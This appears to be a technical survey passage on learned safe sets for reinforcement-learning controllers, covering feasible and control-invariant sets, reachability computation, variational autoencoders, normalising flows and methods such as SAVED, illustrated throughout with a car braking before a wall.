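# Learned safe sets from deep generative models for reinforcement learning controllers

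## Feasible states, safe sets and generative models

A learned safe set is a trained model's approximation of the set of states from which a controller can keep a physical system within its limits. Engineers want such sets for robots, vehicles and industrial plants whose controllers are trained by reinforcement learning. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026), an overview of the field, lists no intrinsic guarantee for controllers that learn without a model of the system. Control theory defines the true set, and deep generative models offer a way to approximate it from recorded data.

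A state $x$ is the list of numbers that describes the system at one moment, such as a car's position and speed. An action $u$ is what the controller chooses within hardware limits, such as how hard to brake. The dynamics $f$ determine the next state, $x_{k+1} = f(x_k, u_k)$. A policy $\pi$, also called a controller, is a rule that turns a state into an action. Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error, without requiring an explicit formula for $f$. After each action, the system or a simulator returns a number called the reward, and training adjusts the policy to raise the expected sum of future rewards.

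Limits are written as inequalities $g(x) \le 0$. Reinforcement learning usually assigns a cost to each violation and caps the expected total cost. Such a cap allows rare disasters. For example, a policy that crashes in one episode out of a hundred satisfies a cap of 0.01 expected crashes per episode. Yu, Ma and colleagues (2022) object in *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that the expected cost spreads the danger of a single state over the whole trajectory.

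The objection has some experimental support. Hao, Liu and Xu (2026), in *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees*, trained four expected-cost methods on simulated emergency braking and tested each from the same 15 starting states. After 1,600 updates, three of the four policies failed to stop in time from at least one state. The fourth always stopped, but its cost averaged 39% above the optimum. The comparison was meant to promote a fifth method, so it is not impartial. Still, the task has only two state variables and a known answer, so a sound method should be able to solve it.

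### A car braking before a wall

In the simplest form of that task, a car drives towards a wall, and its state is its distance $d$ to the wall and its speed $v$. The only limit is $d \ge 0$. The *constraint set* is the set of states that currently satisfy the limits, so here it contains every state in front of the wall, at any speed.

The brakes can slow the car by at most 5 m/s², so it needs at least $v^2/(2 \cdot 5)$ metres to stop from speed $v$, or 40 metres from 20 m/s. If the car is travelling at 20 m/s and the wall is 30 metres away, its state is in the constraint set because it has not hit anything, but no action can prevent a collision. Even with full braking from the start, it hits the wall two seconds later at 10 m/s.

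The *feasible set* is the set of states from which at least one sequence of allowed actions keeps the system within the limits forever. For the car, it is $d \ge v^2/10$. At 30 metres, the highest feasible speed is about 17.3 m/s, and any higher speed at that distance is in the constraint set but outside the feasible set.

The exact boundary depends on the model. Hao and colleagues use a discrete-time version in which the distance shrinks by $v_k \Delta t$ at each step and braking changes only the next speed. With steps of 0.1 s, the stopping distance from 20 m/s in that model is 41 metres instead of 40, which can change whether a state near the boundary counts as safe.

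A single number can express how far a state is from being feasible. Yu and colleagues follow the trajectory from a state, record the worst constraint violation along it, and take the smallest such value that any policy can achieve. They call the result the optimal safety value function $V^*$, and the feasible set is where $V^* \le 0$. If $-d$ measures the car's violation, then $V^* = v^2/10 - d$. At 30 metres and 20 m/s this equals 10: were the wall made of paper, the best driver would come to rest ten metres behind it. The function also obeys a one-step recursion,

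$$V^*(x) = \max\{\, g(x),\ \min_u V^*(f(x,u)) \,\},$$

so the value now is the larger of the present violation and the best value within reach at the next step.

Each policy has its own feasible set, the states from which that policy stays within the limits forever. A timid driver who never brakes harder than 2.5 m/s² needs 80 metres to stop from 20 m/s, so that driver's feasible set lies well inside the car's. *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) gives an emergency-braking example in which a policy trained for only 50 steps drives into states from which a collision is inevitable. After 10,000 steps, this problem has essentially disappeared. Training enlarges the policy's feasible set but not the car's, which depends only on the brakes and the wall.

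### Invariant sets

"For ever" is awkward to check, because it ranges over infinitely long sequences of actions. Invariance replaces it with a condition on a single step. Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, give the two definitions that matter:

- A set $S$ is *control-invariant* if every state $x$ in $S$ has an allowed action $u$ with $f(x,u)$ in $S$.
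- A set $S$ is *forward-invariant* under a given controller $\pi$ if $f(x,\pi(x))$ is in $S$ for every $x$ in $S$.

A set is control invariant if every state in it has an action that keeps the system in the set, and forward invariant under a particular controller if that controller takes such an action. A poor controller can therefore leave a control-invariant set.

The car's constraint set is not control-invariant, because a car one metre from the wall at 20 m/s will hit it whatever action it takes. The set of states in which the car is parked in front of the wall is control-invariant but of little use for driving. The feasible set is also control-invariant. In continuous time, the corresponding test is Nagumo's theorem, which requires only that at each point on the boundary of the set, some allowed action moves the state inwards or along the boundary. Full braking keeps the state on the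 boundary curve $d = v^2/10$ until the car stops at the wall.

A controller can keep a system safe if the system starts in a control-invariant set $S$ that lies inside the constraint set. The proof is by induction. If $x_k$ is in $S$, control invariance guarantees an allowed action that puts $x_{k+1}$ in $S$ as well, and the controller takes it. Every later state is therefore in $S$ and satisfies the limits. *Failure-Aware Iterative Learning of State-Control Invariant Sets* (Amine, Kokolakis and colleagues, 2026) proves this as a lemma for the largest such set. The proof assumes that the controller uses the true dynamics. With an approximate $f$, it may pick an action that keeps the predicted state in $S$ while the real state leaves.

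The feasible set is the largest control-invariant set inside the constraint set. By the induction, every control-invariant set inside the constraint set contains only feasible states. The feasible set is also control-invariant itself. If $x$ is feasible, some sequence of actions keeps the system within the limits forever. After the first action, the remaining actions keep the system within the limits from the next state, so that state is feasible too.

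A controller can stay safe by keeping the system within any control-invariant part of the feasible set, though this restricts its movement. A *learned safe set* may therefore approximate either the whole feasible set or a control-invariant part of it. It can make two kinds of error. A *false acceptance* is an infeasible state that the learned set includes, such as the car at 30 metres and 20 m/s, and it breaks safety. A *false rejection* is a feasible state that the learned set leaves out, such as the car at 45 metres and 20 m/s, and it reduces performance.

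False rejections can still be harmful. Suppose a learned set contains only feasible states but leaves out all speeds between 9 and 11 m/s. A car at 20 m/s has to pass through that band to stop, so the set is not control-invariant, even though it contains no false acceptances. A safety filter, which checks each proposed action and replaces it if it would lead outside the set, would eventually have no action it could allow.

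### Recursive feasibility

The literature on planning controllers discusses the same difficulty under the name *recursive feasibility*. Model predictive control solves an optimisation problem at every step to find a sequence of actions that respects the limits over a finite horizon. It applies the first action, then plans again. Recursive feasibility means that if this problem has a solution now, it will have one at every later step.

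A planner with a short horizon can easily keep finding acceptable plans after a collision has become unavoidable. Suppose a car travelling at 20 m/s towards an obstacle has a planner that looks one second ahead, in steps of 0.1 s. Under full braking the car covers 17.75 metres in that second, so the planner finds an acceptable plan at any distance above 17.75 metres. If its objective also rewards speed, nothing makes it slow the car before then. Stopping takes 41 metres, so the planner continues to find plans for more than 23 metres after the last point at which the car could have stopped, and then it finds none. Yang and colleagues show the effect in simulation with a five-step horizon, where the controller starts to brake hard only once the collision is certain.

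The standard fix is to require that each plan end in a control-invariant terminal set, for instance at a standstill in front of the wall. A solution is then guaranteed to exist at the next step, because the controller can drop the action it has already carried out from the old plan and append one that keeps the system in the terminal set. Schoellig and colleagues point out that the terminal set can be small and simple, because planning extends the region from which the system can reach it.

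In a related and counterintuitive result, Yang and colleagues prove that loosening the planner's constraint shrinks the region in which every acceptable plan leads to another acceptable plan. The looser constraint allows aggressive early actions that use up the room to brake.

### One name for several sets

Papers in this area use "safe set" for different things. Yu and colleagues use it for the constraint set, as do Hao and colleagues. Wang and colleagues use it for a control-invariant set inside the constraint set, and Amine and colleagues also call a set safe when it is control-invariant. The doomed car at 30 metres is therefore inside the "safe set" of the first two papers but outside any "safe set" of the other two. Yang and colleagues criticise earlier work on safe reinforcement learning for using varying and often inconsistent terms, and they add two more of their own.

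| Source | Name for the constraint set | Name for the feasible set |
|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | safe set | largest feasible set |
| Hao and colleagues | safe set | largest feasible set |
| Yang and colleagues | constrained set | maximum endlessly feasible region |
| Wang and colleagues | constraint set | maximal safe set |
| Amine and colleagues | state constraints | maximal control invariant set |

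The difference matters most when a paper reports a guarantee. "The system stays in the safe set" is a claim about the future under either meaning, but "the state is in the safe set" implies something about the future only under the second meaning.

### Why the feasible set is hard to compute

In principle, the procedure is simple. It starts with the constraint set, deletes every state from which no allowed action leads back into the remaining set, and repeats this until nothing changes. For the car at 20 m/s, again with steps of 0.1 s, the first pass deletes all states with distances below 2 metres, and the second deletes those below 3.95 metres. The twentieth pass raises this limit to 30.5 metres, which removes the car at 30 metres. The deletions stop at 41 metres. Amine and colleagues note that the procedure ends after finitely many passes for linear dynamics with flat-sided constraint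 sets.

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability is the standard tool for general nonlinear dynamics. It computes the safety value function by numerically solving a partial differential equation on a grid of states. The solution also provides a controller that steers away from danger and can serve as a backup policy. The computed function converges to the true one as the grid becomes finer, and Wang and colleagues regard the method as the closest practical approximation to the true feasible set when the state has few dimensions.

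The trouble is the grid. With $N$ points along each of $n$ dimensions it has $N^n$ points. Lee (2026), in *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, works out the case of 101 points per dimension:

| State dimensions | Grid points |
|---|---|
| 2 | 10,201 |
| 4 | just over 10⁸ |
| 6 | just over 10¹² |

Storing one value at each point of the last grid takes several terabytes. The braking car's state has two dimensions, while a quadrotor's is usually described with twelve, which at the same resolution requires more than 10²⁴ points.

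In practice, researchers save computation by using fewer grid points in some dimensions. Wang and colleagues model a car on a race track with five state variables, two for position and one each for heading, speed and turning rate. Their grid has only 13 different speeds, but still contains 122 × 82 × 72 × 13 × 17 points, or about 159 million. The computed feasible set lies farther from the edge of the track at higher speeds, for the same reason as in the wall example. They put the practical limit on standard hardware at about six dimensions.

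Faster hardware raises that limit very little. Weekly and Bayen (2026), in *Online Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop*, wrote a solver for graphics processors that handles a four-dimensional grid of 31 points per side, about 920,000 in all, in 16 milliseconds, fast enough to recompute the set while a robot is moving. At 51 points per side, or 6.8 million in all, it takes 0.22 seconds. They write of the exponential growth that "we only move the constants".

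Coarser grids use less memory but are less accurate. In *Online, Reachability-Aware, Sampling-Based Motion Planning* (2026), a reachability computation for a six-dimensional vehicle model ran for more than 115 hours even after the researchers had made the grid coarser, and the solution took up 2.4 gigabytes. The controller that used this solution crashed before finishing a three-lap trial. The researchers attribute the crash to interpolation between grid points that were too far apart.

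A grid computation also needs the dynamics $f$, which users of reinforcement learning often do not have. Neural networks can replace the grid and learn the value function, but Yang and colleagues observe that such methods often lack formal guarantees, and that methods which verify the network tend to run into the scaling problem again. Many users do have a log of past operation. Generative models can use such a log because they learn where the data lie from samples and need no grid.

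### Variational autoencoders

A generative model, here a neural network, learns a probability distribution from samples. Once trained, it can produce new samples that resemble the originals, and many generative models can also estimate how typical a given point is. In work on learned safe sets, the samples are usually logged states, or actions paired with the states in which a controller took them.

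The variational autoencoder, which Diederik Kingma and Max Welling introduced in 2013, assumes that each data point $x$ is generated from a hidden code $z$. The codes follow a simple distribution $p(z)$, normally a standard Gaussian, and the space of codes is called the *latent space*. The model has two networks, a *decoder* $p_\theta(x \mid z)$ that turns a code into a distribution over data points and an *encoder* $q_\phi(z \mid x)$ that turns a data point into a distribution over codes. *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees* (2026) applies the model to states and uses Gaussian distributions for both the encoder and the decoder, as is common.

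Ideally, training would maximise the likelihood of the data, $p_\theta(x) = \int p_\theta(x \mid z)\, p(z)\, dz$. With a neural decoder, nobody can evaluate this integral exactly in practice. Training therefore maximises a quantity that never exceeds the log-likelihood, the *evidence lower bound*:

$$\log p_\theta(x) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{q_\phi(z \mid x)}\big[\log p_\theta(x \mid z)\big] \;-\; \mathrm{KL}\big(q_\phi(z \mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\big).$$

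The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. It is larger when the decoder assigns a higher probability to $x$ given a code drawn from the encoder. With a Gaussian decoder of fixed variance, this amounts to a negative squared reconstruction error. The second term penalises the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the encoder's distribution over codes is from $p(z)$. For a Gaussian encoder with means $\mu_j$ and standard deviations $\sigma_j$, the divergence equals $\tfrac12 \sum_j (\mu_j^2 + \sigma_j^2 - 1 - \log \sigma_j^2)$. A one-dimensional code with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 has zero divergence but carries no information about $x$. A code with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.5 has a divergence of about 2.3, so it is worth using only if it improves the reconstruction term by at least that much.

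The gap between the two sides of the inequality is the divergence between the encoder's distribution and the true distribution of codes given $x$. This gap varies across data points, so a low bound can mean either that a state is rare or that the encoder approximates the true distribution poorly for that state.

Drawing $z$ from $p(z)$ and decoding it produces a sample. A state can be scored with the bound or, more crudely, the reconstruction error, though neither is the exact likelihood. The latent space usually has far fewer dimensions than the data, which is much of the model's appeal when observations are camera images with thousands of pixels.

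### Normalising flows

A normalising flow also starts from a simple latent distribution, but it replaces the two networks with a single invertible map $T$, so that $x = T(z)$ and $z = T^{-1}(x)$. Because the map loses nothing, the density of $x$ follows exactly from the density of $z$. Urain, Tateo and colleagues (2020), in *Structured Policy Representation*, state the change-of-variables formula as follows, up to notation:

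$$p_X(x) = p_Z(z)\,\left|\det \frac{\partial T}{\partial z}\right|^{-1}, \qquad z = T^{-1}(x).$$

The determinant measures how much the map stretches volume near $z$. The density drops where the map spreads the same probability over a larger region. For example, the one-dimensional map $T(z) = 20 + 3z$ turns a standard Gaussian into a distribution of speeds, with a stretch factor of 3 everywhere. The density is 0.399/3, or about 0.133, at 20 m/s and about 0.0015 at 29 m/s, three standard deviations above the mean.

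Useful flows chain many such maps, and the logarithms of their determinants add up. For a general map in $n$ dimensions, computing the determinant takes on the order of $n^3$ operations, so designers choose layers for which it takes fewer operations. A common choice, the coupling layer, splits the vector into two parts. It copies the first part unchanged, then scales and shifts the second by amounts that a neural network computes from the first. The log-determinant is the sum of the log-scales. The layer can be inverted by undoing the shift and then the scaling, without inverting the network.

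Training a flow maximises the log-likelihood of the data directly, rather than a bound on it. The flow can then generate samples, by drawing $z$ and applying $T$, and compute the exact log-likelihood of any state. Its latent space represents the data exactly but has the same number of dimensions, so a flow alone does not compress an image.

With an exact score, a simple rule is to accept $x$ if $\log p_X(x) \ge \tau$. States that score below $\tau$, the *density threshold*, count as outside the learned set. The formula for the density does not determine $\tau$.

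Either kind of model can take a state as an extra input and describe actions instead. The flow in *SAFER* (2022) maps a standard Gaussian variable to actions, given the current state and a learned variable that carries information about safety. Such a model represents a distribution over the actions suitable in a state, rather than a region of the state space.

### Likelihood and feasibility

Neither training objective has a term for the constraints $g$ or the dynamics $f$, so both models can learn about safety only through the choice of data. Both objectives involve data points and codes, along with two networks in the evidence lower bound and a determinant in the flow's likelihood.

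In the car example, suppose that someone trains a flow on distances and speeds logged from careful drivers on a dry road, and fixes a threshold. If rain then reduces the maximum braking from 5 to 2.5 m/s², the feasible boundary at 20 m/s moves from 40 metres to 80. The learned density stays the same because the log has not changed, so a car at 60 metres and 20 m/s gets the same score as before, although its state is no longer feasible. The opposite error can occur even on the dry road. If the drivers in the log never came closer than 70 metres at that speed, the flow may well give a car at 45 metres a very low density, although it could stop with five metres to spare.

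The architecture can encode the dynamics instead. Urain and colleagues put a stable dynamical system in the latent space of a flow and prove that the resulting robot motion is also stable, whatever parameters likelihood training produces. Stability here means that the motion settles towards its target, which does not guarantee that it stays within limits along the way. In one of their experiments the robot also learns to steer around obstacles, but it learns this only from the demonstrations, and the stability proof does not cover it.

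## Where the training states come from and which set they describe

A log with no limit violations can still contain infeasible states, from which a violation is unavoidable. Suppose a recording stops when a car is 30 metres from a wall, travelling at 20 m/s, and can no longer avoid hitting it. Every state in the log satisfies the limit, but the last one is infeasible. A model trained on many such logs can at best learn the constraint set, which contains every state that satisfies the limit. Learning anything about feasibility requires evidence of what can happen after each state. Four kinds of evidence are common, and they lead to different sets.

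| Evidence that a state is safe | What a perfect model would learn from it |
|---|---|
| A successful run passed through the state | The states that past controllers visited on successful runs |
| A planner finds an acceptable plan of $N$ steps | The states that can satisfy the limits for $N$ steps, or, if the plan must end in a terminal set, those that can reach that set in time |
| A simulated backup policy stays within the limits | The backup policy's own feasible set |
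| A grid reachability computation accepts the state | The feasible set, up to grid error |

### States from successful runs

Rosolia and Borrelli (2016), in *Learning Model Predictive Control for Iterative Tasks. A Data-Driven Control Framework*, consider a task that a system repeats from the same starting state, such as a lap of a race track. The target $x_F$ is a state in which the system can rest. After run $j$, their *sampled safe set* is

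$$\mathcal{SS}^j = \bigcup_{i \in M^j} \{x^i_0, x^i_1, x^i_2, \dots\},$$

where $M^j$ lists the runs so far that stayed within the limits and converged to $x_F$. Every state in the set is feasible, because the recording contains a sequence of allowed actions that led safely from it to the target. The set is also control-invariant, since the recorded action leads to the next recorded state.

The set the training states describe may be a small part of the feasible set. If a timid driver brakes at 2.5 m/s² from 20 m/s and stops at a wall, the recorded states lie on the curve $d = v^2/5$. At 10 m/s the driver is 20 metres from the wall, although 10 metres would be enough. A thousand more stops by the same driver would add no states closer to the wall at that speed. The set also leaves out feasible states from which the system cannot reach the target.

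The controller plans $N$ steps ahead and requires the last planned state to lie in the sampled safe set. Rosolia and Borrelli prove that, given one successful run, this planning problem has a solution at every step of every later run. At the start, the first $N$ steps of an old run are a solution. After that, the usual argument for terminal sets gives a solution by appending the recorded action to the rest of the previous plan. The proof assumes an exact model without noise. The first run can perform poorly, and for a race car they suggest driving the track very slowly. Later plans may leave the stored states as long as they return to them, so the car can find faster routes, and the states along those routes are then added to the set.

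A planner that targets a finite set of points has to land on one of them exactly, which is awkward. For linear systems, it can instead target the convex hull of the past safe sets, meaning the stored states and all weighted averages of them. *Sample-Based Learning Model Predictive Control for Linear Uncertain Systems* (2019) proves that this hull is control-invariant even under bounded disturbances. The result does not carry over to nonlinear systems or to cases where the set of allowed states has holes. If a robot passes an obstacle on the left in one run and on the right in the next, the hull contains the obstacle.

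### SAVED, an early density-based safe set

In *Safety Augmented Value Estimation from Demonstrations (SAVED)*, Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2019) used a density model to fill the gaps between the points. Their method is for robots with unknown, random dynamics and for tasks where the only feedback is whether the robot has reached the goal. A person supplies demonstrations, which may be slow but must stay within the limits, and a test for whether a state is within them. The learned set therefore only has to identify the states from which the robot can finish the task.

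The density model uses a top-hat kernel, which spreads equal weight over a ball of radius $\alpha$ around each stored state. The density threshold is zero, so the model accepts a state exactly when some stored state lies within distance $\alpha$. The model is therefore a nearest-neighbour test, and repeat visits to a state make no difference. Thananjeyan and colleagues considered the model adequate because their tasks had fewer than 17 state dimensions.

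The kernel does not depend on the dynamics. One state on the timid driver's curve is 0.8 metres from the wall at 2 m/s. With $\alpha = 3$, the model also accepts a car at the same distance moving at 4 m/s, which needs 1.6 metres to stop. A ball of the same size around the driver's state at 80 metres and 20 m/s contains only feasible states. A fixed width therefore causes false acceptances only close to the boundary.

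Before each action, SAVED samples many action sequences of length $H$, simulates each several times with an ensemble of five neural networks that has learned the dynamics, and resamples around the best ones. A sequence has to meet two conditions:

$$\rho_\alpha(x_{t+H}) > 0, \qquad \mathbb{P}\big(x_t, \dots, x_{t+H} \text{ all satisfy the limits}\big) \ge \beta.$$

The planner discards a sequence if any of its simulations ends outside the learned set, or if more than a fraction $1-\beta$ of them break a limit. The second condition is called a *chance constraint*, and $\beta = 0.8$ allows violations in up to one simulation in five. Since only the end of the plan has to lie in the learned set, the robot can explore outside it as long as it has a way back. After each successful run, SAVED adds the run's states to the set. It also removes very old states, because the current controller may no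 longer be able to finish the task from them.

The simulated tasks were four navigation problems for a point mass, three of them with obstacles, and two for robot arms. Thananjeyan and colleagues compared SAVED with:

- behaviour cloning, which copies the demonstrations;
- PETS, a planner with learned dynamics, once with the same sparse feedback and once with a hand-shaped cost;
- two model-free reinforcement learning methods that also received the demonstrations;
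- SAVED without its safe set.

In the navigation tasks, SAVED never broke a limit and succeeded more often than every other reinforcement learning method with the same sparse feedback. Without the safe set, it succeeded much less often, especially around obstacles. The model-free methods made essentially no progress in 100 training iterations, and after 10,000 their best costs were comparable to SAVED's after 100. In both arm tasks, however, the model-free methods eventually did better than SAVED, and in the simpler one the safe set made no difference.

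In a test on a da Vinci surgical robot, SAVED learned to speed up one arm's part in tying a knot. The arm had to stay within 1 cm of the demonstrated path, and $\beta$ was set to 0.8. SAVED succeeded in over 75% of the first 50 iterations, which took about an hour, while the baselines succeeded in under 5%. The arm occasionally left the permitted tube during training. After training, SAVED tied the knot in all 20 trials, taking 21.9 steps on average, compared with 34 for the demonstrations.

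These results depend on the kernel width, which was 3 for navigation, 15 for the simpler arm task and 0.05 on the surgical robot. SAVED barely explored when the width was too small and entered unsafe regions when it was too large. Lowering $\beta$ led to many more collisions. Each algorithm ran only three times per task, so small differences between methods mean little.

SAVED came without a proof, but in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Safe Sets*, Thananjeyan (2022) later proved guarantees for *ABC-LMPC*, a more idealised relative introduced by Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020). If the controller starts where it can plan back into the safe set, it always has a plan and never breaks a limit. The probability that the system is outside the goal falls to zero, the expected cost does not rise from one iteration to the next, and the region of permitted starting states does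 not shrink.

The theorems rest on strong assumptions. The controller knows the dynamics and the distribution of the noise, which is bounded, and it solves the planning problem exactly. The goal set is control-invariant under every possible disturbance, and any initial controller already reaches it safely. The theorems also define the safe set as every state that the noise could have produced in past runs, whereas SAVED stores only the states that occurred. Thananjeyan notes that a set built from samples is not control-invariant, although more runs improve it, and that the guarantees do not hold when the dynamics are unknown. The theorems therefore provide a rationale for the design but do not apply to the surgical robot. LS3, the extension to camera images, moves the safe set into a latent space and has the same limitation.

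### Labels from a planner

Successful runs show only what past controllers did. A planner can instead label any state an engineer chooses, but what the label means depends on the condition the plan must meet at its end.

A lenient planner only requires that the car has not hit the wall by the end of its horizon. The one-second planner from the recursive feasibility example is lenient, so it would label some states safe even though a crash from them is certain. Yang and colleagues call the states that pass such a test "initially feasible" and stress that this feasibility may be temporary. A strict planner, which requires the plan to end at a standstill, makes the opposite error. The brakes can remove only 5 m/s in one second, so a strict planner with a one-second horizon labels every car faster than 5 m/s unsafe, even one a kilometre from the wall. Lengthening the horizon shrinks the set of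 states the lenient planner accepts and enlarges the set the strict planner accepts. For a car at 20 m/s, the two planners agree once the horizon reaches four seconds.

The strict version is safer because its errors are false rejections. Chakrabarty, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) use it in *Data-Driven Estimation of Reachable and Invariant Sets for Unmodeled Systems*. They label a state feasible if a predictive controller finds an eight-step plan that ends in a small region where a simple controller can hold the system. A classifier trained on these labels can still falsely accept states, so they suggest tightening its threshold until it accepts no sample known to be infeasible. This rules out false acceptances only among the samples they have.

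### Labels from a backup policy

Simulating a backup policy requires no optimisation. An engineer starts the simulator in a state, applies the policy and records whether the system stays within its limits. The safe states form the backup policy's own feasible set, which for the timid driver is much smaller than the car's. If the simulation ends before the car has stopped, it has the same weakness as the lenient planner.

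Trying more backup manoeuvres, and accepting a state if any of them works, can only enlarge the set. Vamsi, Zinage and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Integral Control Barrier Functions for Agile Collision Avoidance*, do this for a small racing car by simulating emergency manoeuvres with a learned model of the car that includes its actuator limits. They argue that much earlier work labelled states by geometry alone, so the networks learned little more than a smoothed outline of the obstacles. The difference between geometric labels and labels from simulated manoeuvres grows with speed, as it does for the car in front of the wall.

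The planner alone was unsafe in 12 of 200 unseen obstacle layouts, and in none with the learned filter. This compares a filter with no filter, so it does not isolate the benefit of the better labels. The labels also inherit any error in the learned model. If that model brakes better than the real car, states from which the real car would crash are labeled safe.

In *Safe Interactive Model-Based Learning*, Gallieri, Mirrazavi Salehian and colleagues (2019) avoid simulating to the end by training a function $V$ on a grid of states, using only one-step predictions under a given controller. If $V$ never increases over a step that starts in the set $V(x) \le l$, that set is forward-invariant under the controller, meaning the system cannot leave it. They can also train the controller together with $V$, but the set still describes only what that controller can do, not what others could achieve.

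Relying on one policy loses less of the feasible set when that policy is better. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a backup policy to reach a small base region that has its own controller, and accepts the states from which the policy arrives in time. For a simulated vehicle at 5 m/s, with three seconds to arrive instead of the usual one, the resulting set covered 98.18% of the grid points that a reachability computation found safe. The policy therefore recovered nearly the whole feasible set, at least in a system small enough to check with that computation.

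A policy's feasible set depends on which states it visits in training. Yu and colleagues prove that a policy which satisfies their safety constraint has the largest feasible set if its starting states cover that set. They usually sample starting states uniformly from the whole constraint set, which includes states where a crash is already inevitable. This is harmless in a simulator but would be unacceptable on a road.

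### Labels from grid reachability

Only grid reachability gives labels that describe the full feasible set without depending on a particular policy or a short horizon. It works only for systems with few state variables, and anyone who has computed the grid already has the set. A network trained on these labels can save memory, but the grid is more useful for checking the sets that other methods learn from other data.

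*Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares its learned set with the grid solution for a simulated car that moves at constant speed around a circular obstacle and can only steer. The car's state consists of its position and heading. The comparison measures the overlap between the two sets and the rates of false acceptances and false rejections. Reporting the two error rates separately matters because a large overlap can hide a thin band of false acceptances along the boundary. Success on a system with three state variables is weak evidence that the method would work on one with twelve.

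### Density, labels and the habits of the driver

Density models can be trained on states from successful runs alone, since they need no examples of failure. But the density they learn reflects how often each state occurred, which depends on the behaviour that collected the data. Suppose a log contains 10,000 feasible states, of which 50 come from hard stops close to the wall. A threshold that excludes the rarest 1% of the data can remove all 50. If the data came from drivers who habitually brake late, the same states would have a high density. SAVED avoids this problem by setting its threshold to zero, but it then accepts the neighbourhood of every stored state, however unusual.

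Classifiers need both safe and unsafe examples, but they can learn that an unvisited state is feasible, whereas a density model rejects it for lack of data. Thananjeyan's thesis contains both approaches, describing the sets built from successes as conservative and those built using failures as "much larger". The larger sets rely on an estimate of the probability that the current policy will break a limit, and a recovery policy takes over when that probability is too high. A larger set is an improvement only if the additional states are feasible.

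Failures are easy to generate in a simulator, but a real plant's log may contain none. A density model is then the natural choice, because it can be trained on safe states alone. Some flow-based methods, however, use no safe samples and learn only from violation signals.

### Sampling near the boundary

Labelled data can be badly unbalanced. When Chakrabarty and colleagues drew random states for a two-dimensional example, they got 97 infeasible states and only one feasible state, so a classifier that rejected every state would have been right 99% of the time. They added the later states of the one successful plan, which are also feasible, and then used the classifier to select which states to label next.

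The most useful training states lie near the boundary of the feasible set, because labels there can change the learned boundary. Random sampling seldom finds these states. For the braking car, sampling distances uniformly from 0 to 100 metres and speeds from 0 to 30 m/s puts only about 2% of states within a metre of the boundary. Logs of careful operation contain even fewer, since the operators stay away from the boundary.

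Chakrabarty and colleagues chose states about which the current classifier was uncertain, while avoiding states similar to those already labelled. They scored the results by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect classifier and does not reward rejecting everything:

| Classifier | 1,000 chosen states | 10,000 random states |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.921 | 0.856 |
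| Support vector machine | 0.957 | 0.905 |
| Neural network | 0.960 | 0.792 |

The variety of the sampled states also mattered. A method that picked only the states closest to the current estimate of the boundary scored 0.772 with the support vector machine, worse than random sampling with ten times the data. An early estimate of the boundary can be wrong, and sampling only around it may never reveal the error.

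If the dynamics are known, boundary states can be computed directly. Dallas, Lew and colleagues (2026), in *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle*, look for trajectories that touch the edge of the constraint set without crossing it. Such a trajectory must be moving along the edge when it touches it. Pontryagin's principle, from optimal control, then determines the actions that led to that point, and integrating backwards in time recovers the trajectory. For the braking car, the only such point is a standstill at the wall. Integrating backwards from it under full braking traces the whole boundary, $d = v^2/10$. In their racing experiments, adding these states to the training data made a learned reachability function converge faster and reproduce the safe set more accurately.

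*VBOC* (2023) also computes boundary states by optimal control, for robot arms. The boundary has one dimension fewer than the set, so at 101 points per dimension a six-dimensional problem needs about 10¹⁰ points instead of 10¹², though the number still grows exponentially with dimension. Accurate boundary data does not ensure that the learned set is control-invariant, so *VBOC* gives no general guarantee of recursive feasibility when a planner uses that set as its terminal set.

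## Variational autoencoders and safe sets in a latent space

A variational autoencoder can help define a safe set in two ways. An engineer can score each state by how well the model fits it and accept those that pass a cut-off, which gives a set of states similar to the training data. Alternatively, the engineer can keep only the encoder, which turns a state into a short code, and train a separate classifier or barrier function to decide which codes are safe, in which case the set depends on how the states were labelled.

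### Familiarity scores

The simplest anomaly score is the reconstruction error. *An Outlier Exposure Approach to Improve Visual Anomaly Detection Performance* (2022) applies it to mobile robots, using a plain autoencoder rather than a variational one. The network compresses each 64 × 64 colour image to 128 numbers and rebuilds it, and the mean squared difference between the two images is the score. Because the network trains only on normal frames, it should rebuild abnormal ones badly. With a variational autoencoder, the score can instead be based on the evidence lower bound, which combines the reconstruction error with a penalty for unusual latent codes.

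The cut-off comes from the training data. *Autoencoder-based Semantic Novelty Detection* (2021) describes earlier work that set it at a multiple of the standard deviation of the reconstruction error. If the errors were Gaussian, a cut-off three standard deviations above the mean would reject about one normal frame in 740. This false-alarm rate on familiar data does not indicate how many dangerous states the set accepts.

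Scoring takes only one pass through the networks, but it can fail on the inputs that matter most for safety. Suppose an obstacle covers 3 × 3 pixels of a 64 × 64 image and the decoder leaves it out. If those nine pixels are wrong by the full brightness range, the mean squared error is only 0.0022. A change in lighting that shifts every pixel by 5% of that range produces a larger error, 0.0025.

A further problem with the evidence lower bound is that variational autoencoders can give spuriously high likelihoods to unfamiliar images, such as handwritten digits when the training images show clothes. *Likelihood Regret* (2020) confirmed this and proposed a different score, which measures how much the likelihood of an input rises when the model is refitted to that input alone. *Likelihood Assignment for Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Generative Models* (2019) found that the likelihood of unfamiliar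 inputs also depends on the prior, which engineers usually choose for convenience.

Some recent robots measure familiarity on latent codes instead of images, using encoders other than variational autoencoders. *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026) compares a humanoid's current state with its training states in the latent space of the control policy, and sets its thresholds from the distances among the training data. *SentryVLA* (2026) pauses a robot arm when an anomaly score on the latent state passes a threshold. In trials with an object out of reach, the monitored arm paused earlier than the unmonitored arm, which kept moving until its built-in protection stopped it. Pausing works for an arm that can stop where it is, but an alarm 30 metres from a wall is too late for a car travelling at 20 m/s.

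### LS3

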